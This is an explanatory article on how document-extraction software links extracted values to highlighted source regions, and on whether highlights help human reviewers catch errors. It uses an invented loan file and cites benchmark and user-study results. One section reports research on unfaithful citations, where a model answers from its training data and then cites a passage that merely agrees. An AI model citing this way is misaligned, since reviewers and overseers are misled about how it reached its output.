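# Linking extracted fields to highlighted source regions in document verification interfaces

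## What does a source-linked verification screen show the reviewer?

Document extraction software reads papers such as payslips, bank statements, tax forms and passports, and copies chosen facts into database fields. It usually starts with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the picture of a page into searchable text. A language model or a set of rules then picks out the fact for each field. Lenders, banks and tax preparers use this software instead of typing in the data by hand. Because it makes mistakes, many of them have a person, the reviewer, check some or all of its output before they use it for a loan or a tax return.

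The reviewer does this check on a source-linked verification screen. One side lists the fields, each with its extracted value, which is whatever the software entered there, such as "gross pay: 4,832.00". The other side shows the document. For each value, the software may also keep a source link, a record of the place in the document that the value belongs to. When the reviewer selects a linked value, the screen goes to that page and marks the place with a box or a tint; the marked area is called the highlighted region.

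How much of the document stays in view depends on how the screen displays the source. A box drawn on the full page leaves the neighbouring lines, column headings and totals visible. A cropped snippet shows a small image of the source beside the value. UiPath's *Compact Validation Station* puts this snippet in the field list, where the reviewer can compare it with the value, and keeps the whole document open on the right. A supporting passage is a quoted sentence or paragraph, shown with or without the full document. According to its developer guide, the file-management company Box provides a short text excerpt and a page number for each value, along with the coordinates of a box where it can. Without the coordinates, the screen can show only the excerpt and page number. On a scanned page, the excerpt may also come from OCR and repeat any digit that OCR misread, whereas a crop or a box shows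 the digit as it appears on the page.

One value can link to several source regions. If a contract states a start date and a duration, the software may work out the end date from them, and Box then links the end date to both.

### A loan file on the screen

Take an invented loan file of five pages. Page 1 is a payslip dated 17 April 2026, the eighth of the year, from an employer who pays every two weeks. Pages 2 to 5 are the applicant's bank statement for April. The lender wants these facts:

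| Field | Correct value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gross pay, this period | 4,832.00 | Payslip, page 1 |
| Gross pay, year to date | 38,656.00 | Payslip, page 1, next column |
| Monthly income | 10,469.33 | Calculated: 4,832.00 × 26 ÷ 12 |
| Closing balance | 4,714.70 | Page 5, which amends the 6,214.70 on page 2 |
| Loan repayments | 312.00 on 3 April and 185.00 on 21 April | Pages 3 and 4 |

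Shortly before the feature's release, Box described how its viewer would work. When the reviewer clicks on this period's gross pay, the viewer takes her to the exact page and the boxed source. She compares the boxed figure with the one in the field and accepts it. If she reads nothing else, she has made a region-only check.

Rossum, whose software reads business documents such as invoices, also links from the page back to the fields. Pointing at a box on the page shows the name of its field, and clicking the box selects that field. A reviewer can therefore start from any number on the page and check which field it went into. Thomson Reuters' *Editing fields* describes a similar feature for tax papers, in which pointing at a highlight shows the form, the field and the captured value.

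Screens also steer the reviewer towards some fields and past others. Box flags values in which its software has low confidence. In Thomson Reuters' product, the cursor starts on the first uncertain field and the Enter key moves it to the next uncertain one, according to Thomson Reuters' *Reviewing data in Verification*. Thomson Reuters also notes that pages the software has verified by itself, from the text stored inside a PDF, stay hidden unless the reviewer asks for them. A reviewer who uses Enter to move through a loan file might therefore never land on a value that the software was confident about but had entered wrongly.

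When a reviewer corrects a value by typing in Box's viewer, Box labels the field "Edited" and removes both the confidence level and the box marking the source on the page. Box says this shows that the value now comes from a person, but it leaves a second reviewer with no link back to the page. Rossum instead recommends correcting a value by moving its box to the right place, and an administrator can turn off typing so that this is the only way to make a correction. Thomson Reuters turns a yellow highlight green after an update, but green also marks values that OCR read with fairly high confidence, so a colleague can't tell from the colour alone whether anybody has looked at the value. In Rossum's product, green means that a user has checked the value.

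A blank field gives the reviewer nothing to click. Rossum says its software shows a message and blocks confirmation of the document only if an administrator has set the field as required. In Thomson Reuters' product, the reviewer fills a gap by finding the fact, marking its place on the page image and typing it in. Thomson Reuters' *Step 2* adds that the software captures nothing from documents outside its list of standard forms. UiPath says that fields without a prediction appear as empty cells on the screen where its customers label documents, and that one press of a Confirm button can mark them all as missing. Extend's *Bounding Boxes & Citations*, describing an older way of setting up its product, allows a box on a blank only when the document itself shows the blank, for instance as an empty space on a form.

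### Six faults

The simplest error is a misread digit. The payslip shows 4,832.00, but the software enters 4,332.00. In *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for models that extract facts from document images, a model read a tax amount of 2.32 as 4.32. *FinCriticalED* (2025), which tests OCR on financial documents, reports a case where 21,429,000 became 21,829,000, a one-digit error that changes the amount by 400,000.

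In a wrong-instance error, the software copies a value correctly from the document, but the value belongs to another field, period, person or account, as when it enters the year-to-date 38,656.00 as this period's pay. *UNIKIE-BENCH* includes real cases: a net total entered as the gross amount, and an address taken from a nearby line. One cause is the loss of layout. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), which tests language models on noisy scans, reports that they pair labels with the wrong values especially on forms, because converting a two-dimensional form into a string of text removes positional cues. A payslip with "this period" and "year to date" in adjacent columns seems prone to this error. Neither paper's account of these errors gives a rate that would apply to loan files.

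A superseded value matches the page it came from but is changed by a later page. The bank statement shows a closing balance of 6,214.70 on page 2, but page 5 amends it to 4,714.70 because a deposit of 1,500.00 came back unpaid. The software enters the first figure. Thomson Reuters addresses one version of this problem in *Step 3*, where the software looks for documents that share identifiers, such as the form name, and shows possible duplicates side by side so that the reviewer can mark the outdated pages. This comparison would probably miss an amending note inside a single bank statement, because the note is not a duplicate form.

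An omission is information that is in the document but missing from the extracted data. Here the software captures the repayment of 312.00 but misses the 185.00 that went to a second lender on 21 April, so the applicant's debts look smaller than they are. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compared a language model with a human extractor on ultrasound reports. The model was right on 97.3% of date fields and 92.7% of numeric fields, and the remaining errors were mainly omissions and failures to fit values to the required fields, such as not fully splitting a measurement in several dimensions. Medical reports differ considerably from bank statements, but leaving a field blank when the document contains the fact is evidently an ordinary error. LandingAI's *Building Human-in-the-Loop Review Workflows for Document AI* nevertheless tells customers that an empty result means the field is absent from the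 document, not that extraction failed, and advises them to send blanks to a separate queue for missing data. The repayments field in the loan file isn't blank, because it holds one correct entry and lacks another.

The software can also calculate or convert a value wrongly. It multiplies the two-weekly pay by two, as if the employer paid twice a month, and enters a monthly income of 9,664.00, which is 805.33 too low. An older edition of the Selling Guide from Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from US lenders, gives the correct formula (multiply by 26 pay periods and divide by 12 months) and requires the lender to compare the result with year-to-date earnings. In this file, year-to-date earnings of 38,656.00 over eight payslips average 4,832.00 each, which matches the two-weekly pay. A calculation error can also make income too high. Fannie Mae's *B3-3.1-01, General Income Information* (2024)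 gives the example of an annual bonus paid on 31 March, which greatly inflates the monthly average if the lender divides it by three instead of twelve. Units can cause similar errors. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026), a study of bank customer files, names magnitude as a main source of error because Indonesian accounts may state amounts in thousands or in millions.

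Last, the value may be correct but its link wrong. The software enters the repayment of 312.00 on 3 April, but the box is higher up on page 3, around a transfer of 312.00 that the applicant made from her savings the day before. UiPath's *Validating extraction predictions* lists this as a known limitation and notes that the wrong highlight is usually on the first match in the document. Wrong or missing links do not lower the accuracy score that UiPath's software reports, and the software does not flag them as mismatches. The score therefore does not measure how often a click takes the reviewer to the wrong text, which depends on how the software finds the region.

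### Measuring a review

The catch rate is the share of wrong values that reviewers reject or correct. Computing it requires knowing which values are wrong, so researchers often insert wrong values on purpose, called seeded errors. A false rejection occurs when a reviewer marks a correct value as wrong. The misplaced link in the loan file can cause one, because a reviewer who sees "transfer from savings" in the box may strike out a repayment that the applicant actually made.

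Both the catch rate and the false rejection rate are necessary. If ten of 200 extracted values are wrong, a reviewer who accepts everything leaves the data 95% correct but has a catch rate of zero. A reviewer who rejects everything catches all ten errors but also rejects 190 correct values. A useful reviewer might catch eight errors and falsely reject four values, for a catch rate of 80% and a false rejection rate of about 2%. An omission leaves no wrong value to reject, so the missing second repayment counts toward the catch rate only if the tester lists it beforehand as something to find.

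*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses "overreliance" to mean accepting or following an incorrect recommendation from an AI system. In field checking, this means accepting a wrong value, so when reviewers must rule on every value, the overreliance rate is the share of wrong values they fail to catch. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Overreliance can also occur without this bias, as when a reviewer carefully checks a blurred scan but accepts a wrong value because she mistakes a 3 for an 8.

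### Less searching or less reading?

People who build or study these screens disagree about how the link affects reading. Some expect it to remove only the search. The reviewer clicks to reach the repayment of 3 April instead of leafing through the statement, then reads the line and its surroundings as carefully as before. Others think the search was part of the reading. A reviewer who turns pages to find the closing balance may notice the amendment on page 5 or a second lender's name, which she would miss by clicking straight to the balance.

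LandingAI's guide to review workflows presents the change as a gain, a "confirm-or-correct action rather than a full document read". That phrase nearly describes the region-only check. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers in food science, warns, "Evidence availability does not ensure scrutiny." Trials such as the one in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which gave some participants the full document and others retrieved passages, can test these two expectations against each other, which vendors' figures mostly cannot do.

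The best-known figures are for time saved. In *How a Global Tier-1 Bank Transformed Client Due Diligence with LandingAI*, Lee reports that an unnamed bank cut manual document review by 40–60% in its know-your-customer work, the identity and ownership checks that banks must make on clients. Single documents in this work run to 200 or 300 pages. Lee also claims "high-accuracy extraction", but publishes no error rate or catch rate and does not explain how the bank measured the time. Even if the figure is right, we can learn little from it about source links, because the bank introduced automatic extraction and the new way of reviewing together. LandingAI also claims that showing the region cuts a review task from minutes to seconds, but provides no measurement. Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview* claims that on-screen cues reduce handling time per document, also without giving a number.

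LandingAI's *Audit ready document extraction for banking and fintech* does give an accuracy figure, which comes from Autyn, a customer that processes loan files. Autyn reports that extracting the income data from a borrower's papers takes one to three minutes, compared with one to two hours by hand, and that 94–98% of fields are correct. The accuracy and the one-to-three-minute time both describe the software's extraction. At that accuracy, a file of fifty fields would contain one to three wrong values on average, and LandingAI gives no figure for how many of those a reviewer finds when the source region is highlighted.

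## How does software find the region for a value, and how does the link go wrong?

Software can store a value without a source link. Extend's *Bounding Box Citations*, which documents a ready-made review panel, requires each field record to hold the extracted value but makes the location (a page and an area on it) optional. The record doesn't include how the software found the location, so a reviewer who sees a box can't tell whether it marks the words the software copied or text that a search found afterwards.

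### Choosing among the words on the page

The link is most direct when software picks each value from words that OCR has already located. *Selective Labeling* (Zhou, Wendt and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system at Google. For each field, the system gathers all text of the right type as candidates. For an invoice date, these are all the dates on the invoice. A neural network scores how likely each candidate is to be the right one, and the top candidate becomes the extracted value if its score passes the field's threshold. The software can then draw the box using the position it already has for that candidate.

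The network chooses from many candidates. In a sample of 100 retail finance documents, Zhou and colleagues had about 76,000 candidates for 11 fields. On the payslip in the invented loan file, the candidates for this period's gross pay would include 4,832.00, the year-to-date 38,656.00 and every deduction. If the network gives 38,656.00 the highest score, the software makes a wrong-instance error and draws the box in the year-to-date column. The link accurately shows where the software copied the value from, but it doesn't show that the value belongs in the field.

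The box can also mark the right number while the field contains a misread one. *From Pixels to Pairs* tested five open-weight language models on OCR text and found that recognition errors damaged the exact values more than the models' ability to identify the fields. The models worked from plain text and drew no boxes, but the same pattern in a verification interface would put the box in the right place and a wrong digit in the field. The reviewer could see the error by comparing the field with the page image.

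Software that only chooses among printed words can't produce the monthly income of 10,469.33, because no page contains that number, so a later step has to calculate it. The software also misses any value it never gathered as a candidate. Zhou and colleagues report that this happens more often with names and addresses than with dates and prices.

### Searching for the value afterwards

A language model can instead read the page and write out the value. Its output is text with no position attached, so the software has to look for a region to highlight. In post-hoc matching, the software runs OCR, searches the page for text that resembles the value, and uses position to choose between multiple matches. *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard approach in deployed systems.

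Searching for a value can lead to the wrong region when the value appears more than once. Suppose the applicant worked no overtime, so the payslip shows 4,832.00 first beside "basic salary" and then beside "gross pay". The software correctly enters 4,832.00 as gross pay, but the search returns both places. If the software keeps the first match, it draws the box around the basic salary. The reviewer sees the right amount beside the wrong label and has to work out whether the value or only the link is wrong. Also looking for the words "gross pay" near each match would help, as long as the employer uses a label close to the field's name.

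The payslip gives the pay date as "17 April 2026", but the software stores it as 2026-04-17, so a search for the exact text finds nothing. A fuzzy search, which tolerates some differing characters, may do worse by highlighting the wrong text. If the payslip number is 2026-04-08, the software could highlight that instead, because it differs from the stored date in only two of ten characters, while the printed date has its parts in a different order and the month spelled out. Converting all dates on the page to one format before comparing them avoids this, although the software must still decide which number is the month in a date like 03/04/2026.

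A search can't find the correct monthly income, 10,469.33, because it is calculated and doesn't appear in the documents. The software can leave the value without a box or, if it kept a record of the calculation, link it to the two-weekly pay of 4,832.00 that went into it. The search might, however, find a match for the wrong monthly income, 9,664.00, which comes from doubling the two-weekly pay. If the lender also has the applicant's second payslip of the year, that page shows 9,664.00 as gross pay for the year to date, and the software would draw a box around that figure as the source of the wrong income.

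A wrong value can still get a matching highlight because the software searches for the value itself and accepts a region whose text resembles it. A reviewer who checks only that region repeats the same comparison. For example, a model might wrongly enter 38,656.00 as this period's pay. The search finds 38,656.00 in the year-to-date column and draws a box around it, and the reviewer sees that the numbers match. The column heading would reveal the error, but it is outside a tight box. The highlight therefore shows that similar text exists in the document, but not where the model got the value.

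A missing match is more informative than a found one. If the model invents a number, or misreads a digit that OCR reads correctly, an exact search will usually return nothing. But correct values that the software reformatted or calculated also have no exact match, so a missing box is only a reason to check the value.

#### A visible match score

*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a tool from the Australian research agency CSIRO that fills tables with data from scientific papers. To help users check a table GPT-4o has written, SCILIRE compares each cell with the paper by fuzzy matching and displays the strength of the match as a graded signal. Users can also see the three paragraphs that rank highest in a keyword search, with the shared words in bold.

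Bölücü and colleagues call the signal a hallucination checker. It seems reasonable for that purpose, since an invented value should match poorly. But on the loan file, it would presumably give a perfect score to 38,656.00, which is in the wrong field, and a poor score to 10,469.33, which is in the right one.

SCILIRE's users can also ask GPT-4o to explain a value. The prompt instructs the model to find the paragraph showing that the attribute has this value. It presents the value as correct and includes no option for answering that the paper gives a different one.

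Scientists used SCILIRE in four projects. Some preferred to check values against the original PDF, and others against the supporting paragraphs. In the environmental project, the share of values that users edited fell from 35% in the first round to 3% in the last, and checking time fell from 13 minutes to 3 minutes per paper. In the medical manufacturing project, the share edited rose from 12% to 25%, and checking time rose from 6 to 9 minutes. By the last round, the model was working with examples that users had corrected, so better extraction could explain the drop in edits in the environmental project, but so could less careful checking. Bölücü and colleagues didn't plant errors or include a group that worked without the match signal, so their results don't establish whether the signal helped users catch a larger share of errors.

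### Asking the model for its source

A language model can also return a source along with the value. It may quote the passage, give the number of a word or line if the software has numbered them, or give the coordinates of a box. Software can check a quotation by searching the document for its exact words and discarding it if they aren't there. A valid line number always refers to text in the document, though it may be the wrong text. Coordinates can point anywhere on the page, including blank paper.

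Even when the text a model cites is in the document, it may not be enough to produce the answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, numbered the sentences in scientific papers, Wikipedia articles, contracts and medical texts, and asked models which sentences contributed to an answer. They then asked the question again with only those sentences as context. The sentences GPT-4o picked reproduced the answer in 74% of cases, those from GPT-4o mini in 65% and those from Gemini 2 Flash in 53%. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

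A passage can also support the answer without being what the model used. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction for systems that retrieve documents and answer questions from them. It calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that document. Post-rationalization is the paper's term for when a model answers from what it learned in training and then attaches a document that happens to agree. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

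Suppose the software has to enter the city where an applicant's employer is based. The employer is well known, and the model fills in the city from its training data, then cites the address line on the payslip. If that line names the same city, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The reviewer can still confirm this value by reading the line. But if she uses the citation to judge the software, she would conclude that the model reads addresses properly, when it could enter the wrong city for an applicant who works at another branch of the same company.

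A quotation or box from the model proves, at most, that the model gave this location along with the value. If the text there supports the value, the reviewer has evidence for it, but she still doesn't know what the model used to produce it.

### Finding the smallest text that gives the same answer

Lin and colleagues propose a way to test a passage instead of relying on the model's claim about it. Their tool, BLIP, takes a question, a full text and a model's answer. It looks for a set of sentences from which the same model can produce an equivalent answer without the rest of the text. The set is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer.

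Trying every possible set of sentences is out of the question, since a text of *n* sentences has 2ⁿ of them. Even deleting one sentence at a time from the full text took over two hours per question on papers averaging about 9,000 tokens (word fragments), and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question. BLIP gets there faster in two phases:

1. It cuts the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by how closely they relate to the question and answer. It adds blocks in that order until the model gives the same answer again. If about eight blocks aren't enough, it switches to a binary search for the number it needs.
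2. It then deletes sentences from what is left, first one, then two, then four and so on. Whenever a deletion changes the answer, it puts the sentences back and starts again from one. It repeats the whole pass until it can't delete anything more.

With GPT-4o mini, finding the passage cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question and took about four to ten seconds. The passages averaged 3% to 11% of the text. Lin and colleagues report 100% accuracy, which follows from the design because BLIP only returns passages that reproduce the answer. A more informative test used tables of films and restaurants where the true source rows were known. BLIP returned exactly those rows for 96–100% of questions, compared with 62–79% when GPT-4o named its own sources.

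When BLIP highlights a passage, that passage is sufficient for the model to give the answer. Several passages can be sufficient, though, so the model may have used a different one when it read the whole document. The passage may also be sufficient for a bad reason. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about when a paper was published, where one of the passages that gives the right year is a bibliography entry for a different paper. They say that only a person can tell such a passage from a good one.

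When the answer is wrong, BLIP finds the smallest text that produces it. In the loan file, the model can produce the superseded closing balance of 6,214.70 without the amendment on page 5, so BLIP would most likely remove the amendment, the only place that shows the error.

Calculated values are also hard to link to a source region. Lin and colleagues point out that if the question asks for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the number 3 alone is a minimal passage, because the average of 3 alone is also 3. A reviewer who saw only the 3 couldn't check the calculation.

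A small user study also tested BLIP with eight participants and four documents: police reports, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial document. Participants judged answers with a passage from BLIP, with a passage from an ordinary retrieval system, and with no passage. They rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness and the retrieved ones 3.1. They judged that BLIP's passages had the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for the retrieved ones. On the financial document, which is closest to a loan file, BLIP's passages scored 5 out of 5 for usefulness but had the right amount of information only 63% of the time. Without a useful passage, participants typically tried about two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches.

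These are opinions about the passages. Lin and colleagues give no catch rate, so we don't know from the study whether the participants who liked a short passage would have noticed a wrong answer.

### How often is the box in the right place?

Researchers usually score a box by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the software's box shares with the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. A perfect box scores 1. IoU doesn't quite measure what a reviewer needs. If the software marks a whole line of the payslip that is five times as wide as the number, the IoU is only 0.2, even though the number is inside the box. A box one line too low on the bank statement scores 0 and may surround somebody else's payment.

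Harikrishnan and colleagues compared two ways of finding boxes for values that Gemini 3 Flash had extracted: post-hoc matching and a second, smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The second model received the page, the field names and the values, and returned the boxes. They tested it as released and after training it on 10,500 documents with known boxes. The table shows the share of fields for which each method found the right region.

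| How the software found the box | Familiar documents (DocILE and KVP10k) | Shareholding notices (Form-NLU) | Foreign-agent filings (VRDU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc matching | 56.5% | 68.6% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained for this task | 42.1% | 1.9% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained for this task | 85.2% | 58.6% | 69.9% |

On the familiar documents, post-hoc matching found no match for 7.5% of fields. That leaves roughly 36% where it drew a box that didn't overlap the right region enough to count, so a reviewer would have seen misplaced boxes far more often than missing ones. The results also varied by type of field. In one column of currency amounts, the search found no match for 688 of 1,263 values.

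Training helped a great deal on documents like those in the training set, but the trained model did worse than plain matching on the shareholding notices, which were new to it. A lender that receives payslips from hundreds of employers would probably get results somewhere in between, and would have to measure them.

Harikrishnan and colleagues also tested how useful a match between the box and the value is for judging whether each is correct. They trained a classifier to estimate whether each value was right and, separately, whether its box was right. They then gave it two more inputs, how well the text inside the box matched the value and how many places in the document contained that value. They scored the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

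With boxes from the untrained model on familiar documents, the extra facts raised the score for judging boxes from 0.681 to 0.848, but the score for judging values only from 0.730 to 0.773. With boxes from the trained model, the score for values rose more, from 0.793 to 0.906. Harikrishnan and colleagues explain that the comparison only becomes meaningful once the boxes are usually right. The trained model also sees the field's name. Unlike a search for the value alone, it can presumably box the correct field even when the text there differs from the extracted value, and the mismatch then reveals the error.

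Other benchmarks find that software identifies the right page much more often than the right spot on it. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) counts a field as correct only if the value is right and its box has an IoU of at least 0.5. LlamaExtract Agentic Plus came first on this measure with an F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong answers, of 46.4%. It scored 84.9% when it only had to give the right page. Datalab, another product, scored 2.0% for boxes and 48.5% for pages. Zhang and colleagues work for the company that sells LlamaExtract, so the ranking needs independent confirmation, but they had little reason to understate their own product's score. The general-purpose commercial models and coding agents in their test returned no word-level boxes.

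*ExStrucTiny* (2026), a benchmark for extracting information from document images, prompted models to output bounding boxes directly. The best average IoU was 14.4%, while the best model gave the right page 84.3% of the time. Correct text didn't reliably come with a correct location. A separate component for finding the box may help. In the examples in *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Document Question Answering via VLMs* (2025), prompted models placed boxes far from the answer, while a dedicated component placed its box close to it.

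People also disagree about where to draw boxes. In *ViDoRe V3* (2026), a benchmark for finding and using evidence in long documents, human annotators' boxes had an average IoU of 0.497 with each other. They were marking evidence for whole questions, which leaves more room for disagreement than marking a single amount on a payslip. Still, an IoU of 14.4% looks less extreme next to 49.7% than next to 100%. Disagreement between people doesn't explain the whole gap, because Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B did well below human level even on pages where the annotators largely agreed.

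## Why might showing the source make a reviewer check more, or check less?

Even when the highlight is in the right place, the reviewer still decides whether to compare the highlighted text with the extracted value and whether to read anything else. Researchers have studied a similar decision in people who get advice from AI systems, and they disagree about how showing evidence beside an answer affects checking. Some expect people to check more because the evidence makes checking easier, while others expect people to check less because they treat the presence of evidence as proof that the answer is right.

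### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often accept wrong AI answers because they weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer, perhaps without noticing, and decide that checking isn't worth it. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if checking with its help takes much less effort than doing the task alone. They think many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations didn't meet this condition. In one of those experiments, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question.

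Five experiments tested the idea with 731 crowd workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the route to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the error. During training, participants learned whether their answers were right, but during the test they did not.

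Small mazes had 10 × 10 squares, medium ones 25 × 25 and large ones 50 × 50. Some participants got the route as written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a highlight. Others saw a highlight that made errors more obvious by stopping at the wall or turning blue after it. The table shows how much each change reduced overreliance, with 95% intervals in brackets. If an interval includes zero, the experiment doesn't establish an effect.

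| Change | Maze | Reduction in overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route added to the suggestion | Small | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Highlighted route added to the suggestion | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Highlighted route added to the suggestion | Large | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted route added, repeated in the bonus experiment | Large | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
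| Highlighted route instead of written directions | Large | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Route that stops at the wall, compared with no route | Large | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Large | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

These figures appear to be differences in log-odds, not percentage points. If so, 1.74 means that the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were nearly six times as high without the highlight. Written directions did no better than the suggestion alone. The 15 participants whose highlight turned blue after the wall accepted no wrong suggestions. Raising the bonus fiftyfold also reduced overreliance, but less than adding the highlight did.

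The last experiment measured how much of a 100-credit reward participants would give up to see the route as well as the suggestion. They gave up about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlight than for written directions.

The highlighted routes were better evidence than a source link usually provides. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately made them "perfect", so when a suggestion was wrong, the error was always on the highlighted route. A box on a payslip can similarly show a misread digit, but not a wrong-instance error, because the box and the field show the same number. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, Vasconcelos says developers have few techniques that make checking much easier than doing the task by hand. A source link is arguably one of them, at least for errors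 that are visible in the box.

Before their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran two studies with a task much closer to document verification. Participants answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia text, and some saw the AI's answer highlighted in it. The highlight didn't seem to have a large effect, so they stopped both studies early and published no effect sizes. They think five paragraphs were too easy to skim for the highlight to help much. Among participants who had five paragraphs and no highlight, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched. If that explanation is right, a highlight should help more in a 300-page client file than on a one-page payslip, but neither study used a text long enough to test this.

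Harder tasks don't always make explanations more useful. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* that explanations pointing to features of the case reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones, the reverse of the maze pattern. The two results may be compatible, because a large maze takes longer to search but anyone can see a line crossing a wall, while other decisions are hard because the person doesn't know what a right answer looks like. A highlighted box helps a reviewer search a long bank statement, but it doesn't supply the knowledge needed to decide whether a returned deposit changes the closing balance.

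### What a highlight can prove

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They list 29 tasks from published experiments and judge that the explanation made verification possible in five. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Three of the other 24 seemed to show the same gain, but people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence achieved it too. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already public, which weakens this evidence.

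A highlight can settle some questions but mislead on others. The highlighted words "born in Ulm" in a trusted source are enough to show where Albert Einstein was born. Fok and Weld contrast this with an AI that calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, although the review ends by calling the film terrible. The closing balance in the invented loan file is like the film review, because the highlighted 6,214.70 on page 2 looks like good evidence until the reviewer reads the amendment on page 5.

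A highlight can confirm an extracted value but can't refute it. If the box surrounds the wrong text, the value may still be correct and appear elsewhere on the page. The reviewer then has to search the page herself, so the highlight saves her no time.

Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer. By that argument, a box found by post-hoc matching works just as well if it lets the reviewer verify the value.

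Other questions require the reviewer to compare candidates. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three reachable exits, where the task is to find the nearest. They expect that showing the route to the AI's choice wouldn't help much, whereas showing the shortest route to each exit would. They didn't test this, but checking gross pay for the current period seems to pose the same problem. If the interface wrongly highlights the year-to-date figure, the box doesn't draw attention to the correct figure in the next column.

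Incomplete evidence can still help. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and Tag, 2025), participants had to find shortest paths in networks and correct spelling and grammar in short texts. They saw the AI's suggestion with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more.

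### Evidence taken as proof

According to the opposing account, people respond to the presence of an explanation without taking in its content. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which the presence of an explanation raised trust in the AI's recommendation, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study in which explanations containing no information raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. They compare this result to an older experiment in which people agreed more often to a request to use a photocopier if it ended with "because I have to make copies".

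On a verification screen, the highlighted box could act as an empty reason to accept a value. The reviewer may see that the value has a source and accept it without comparing the digits.

Vasconcelos and colleagues note, however, that some studies found explanations increased trust and others found no significant effect. If people treated any explanation as a reason to trust the AI, written directions should have increased overreliance in their maze experiments, but they didn't. The experiments weren't a demanding test of this account, because the researchers had removed features known to affect trust, such as information about the AI's accuracy. Reporting trust in a questionnaire also differs from accepting a wrong answer, which can be measured more directly in experiments that show citations beside wrong answers.

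### Both accounts in one inequality

The two accounts fit into a single inequality, which is this reference's own shorthand and not a published formula. A reviewer checks a value when

**q × d × L > c**

Here *q* is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the value is wrong, and *d* is the chance that the check reveals an error if there is one. *L* is the loss from missing an error, measured in the seconds of work she would do to avoid it, and *c* is the number of seconds the check takes. A highlight lowers *c* because it takes her straight to the source. It may also lower *q* if the box makes the value look confirmed, and *d* if she compares the numbers without reading the column heading.

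In an invented example, the reviewer believes that 2% of values are wrong. Reading the page takes 46 seconds and reveals 90% of errors, while checking only the highlighted region takes 10 seconds and reveals 60%. The table compares a less careful reviewer, with *L* = 1,200, and a more careful one, with *L* = 3,000.

| Reviewer and check | Expected gain (q × d × L) | Time (c) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
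| L = 1,200, reads the page | 21.6 | 46 | −24.4 |
| L = 1,200, checks the region | 14.4 | 10 | 4.4 |
| L = 3,000, reads the page | 54 | 46 | 8 |
| L = 3,000, checks the region | 36 | 10 | 26 |

A highlight can help a careless reviewer and harm a careful one. Suppose that checking only the highlighted region catches 60% of errors, while reading the whole page catches 90%. Without a highlight, the careless reviewer skips the page and catches nothing, so the highlight raises her catch rate to 60%. The careful reviewer would have read the whole page, but checking the region catches more errors for the effort, so she does that instead and her catch rate falls to 60%.

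The careful reviewer could check the region and then read the rest of the page. That would take another 36 seconds and raise her chance of finding an error by 30 percentage points, which is worth only 18 seconds to her. Reading on is worthwhile only if *L* is above 6,000. In this example, the highlight raises the catch rate for reviewers with an *L* between about 830 and 2,560, lowers it for those between 2,560 and 6,000, and leaves it unchanged for everyone else.

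The average catch rate can rise even when highlighting makes careful reviewers less accurate. In a team with equal numbers of the two types of reviewer, the highlight raises the average from 45% to 60%, although the careful reviewers miss four times as many errors as before.

These results depend on *q* staying at 2%. If seeing the box leads both reviewers to believe that only 0.5% of values are wrong, the region-only check is worth 3.6 seconds to one and 9 seconds to the other. The check takes 10 seconds, so neither would do it and neither would catch any errors.

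The reviewer can also misjudge *d*. If she thinks the region reveals as many errors as the whole page, she has no reason to read further, however large *L* is.

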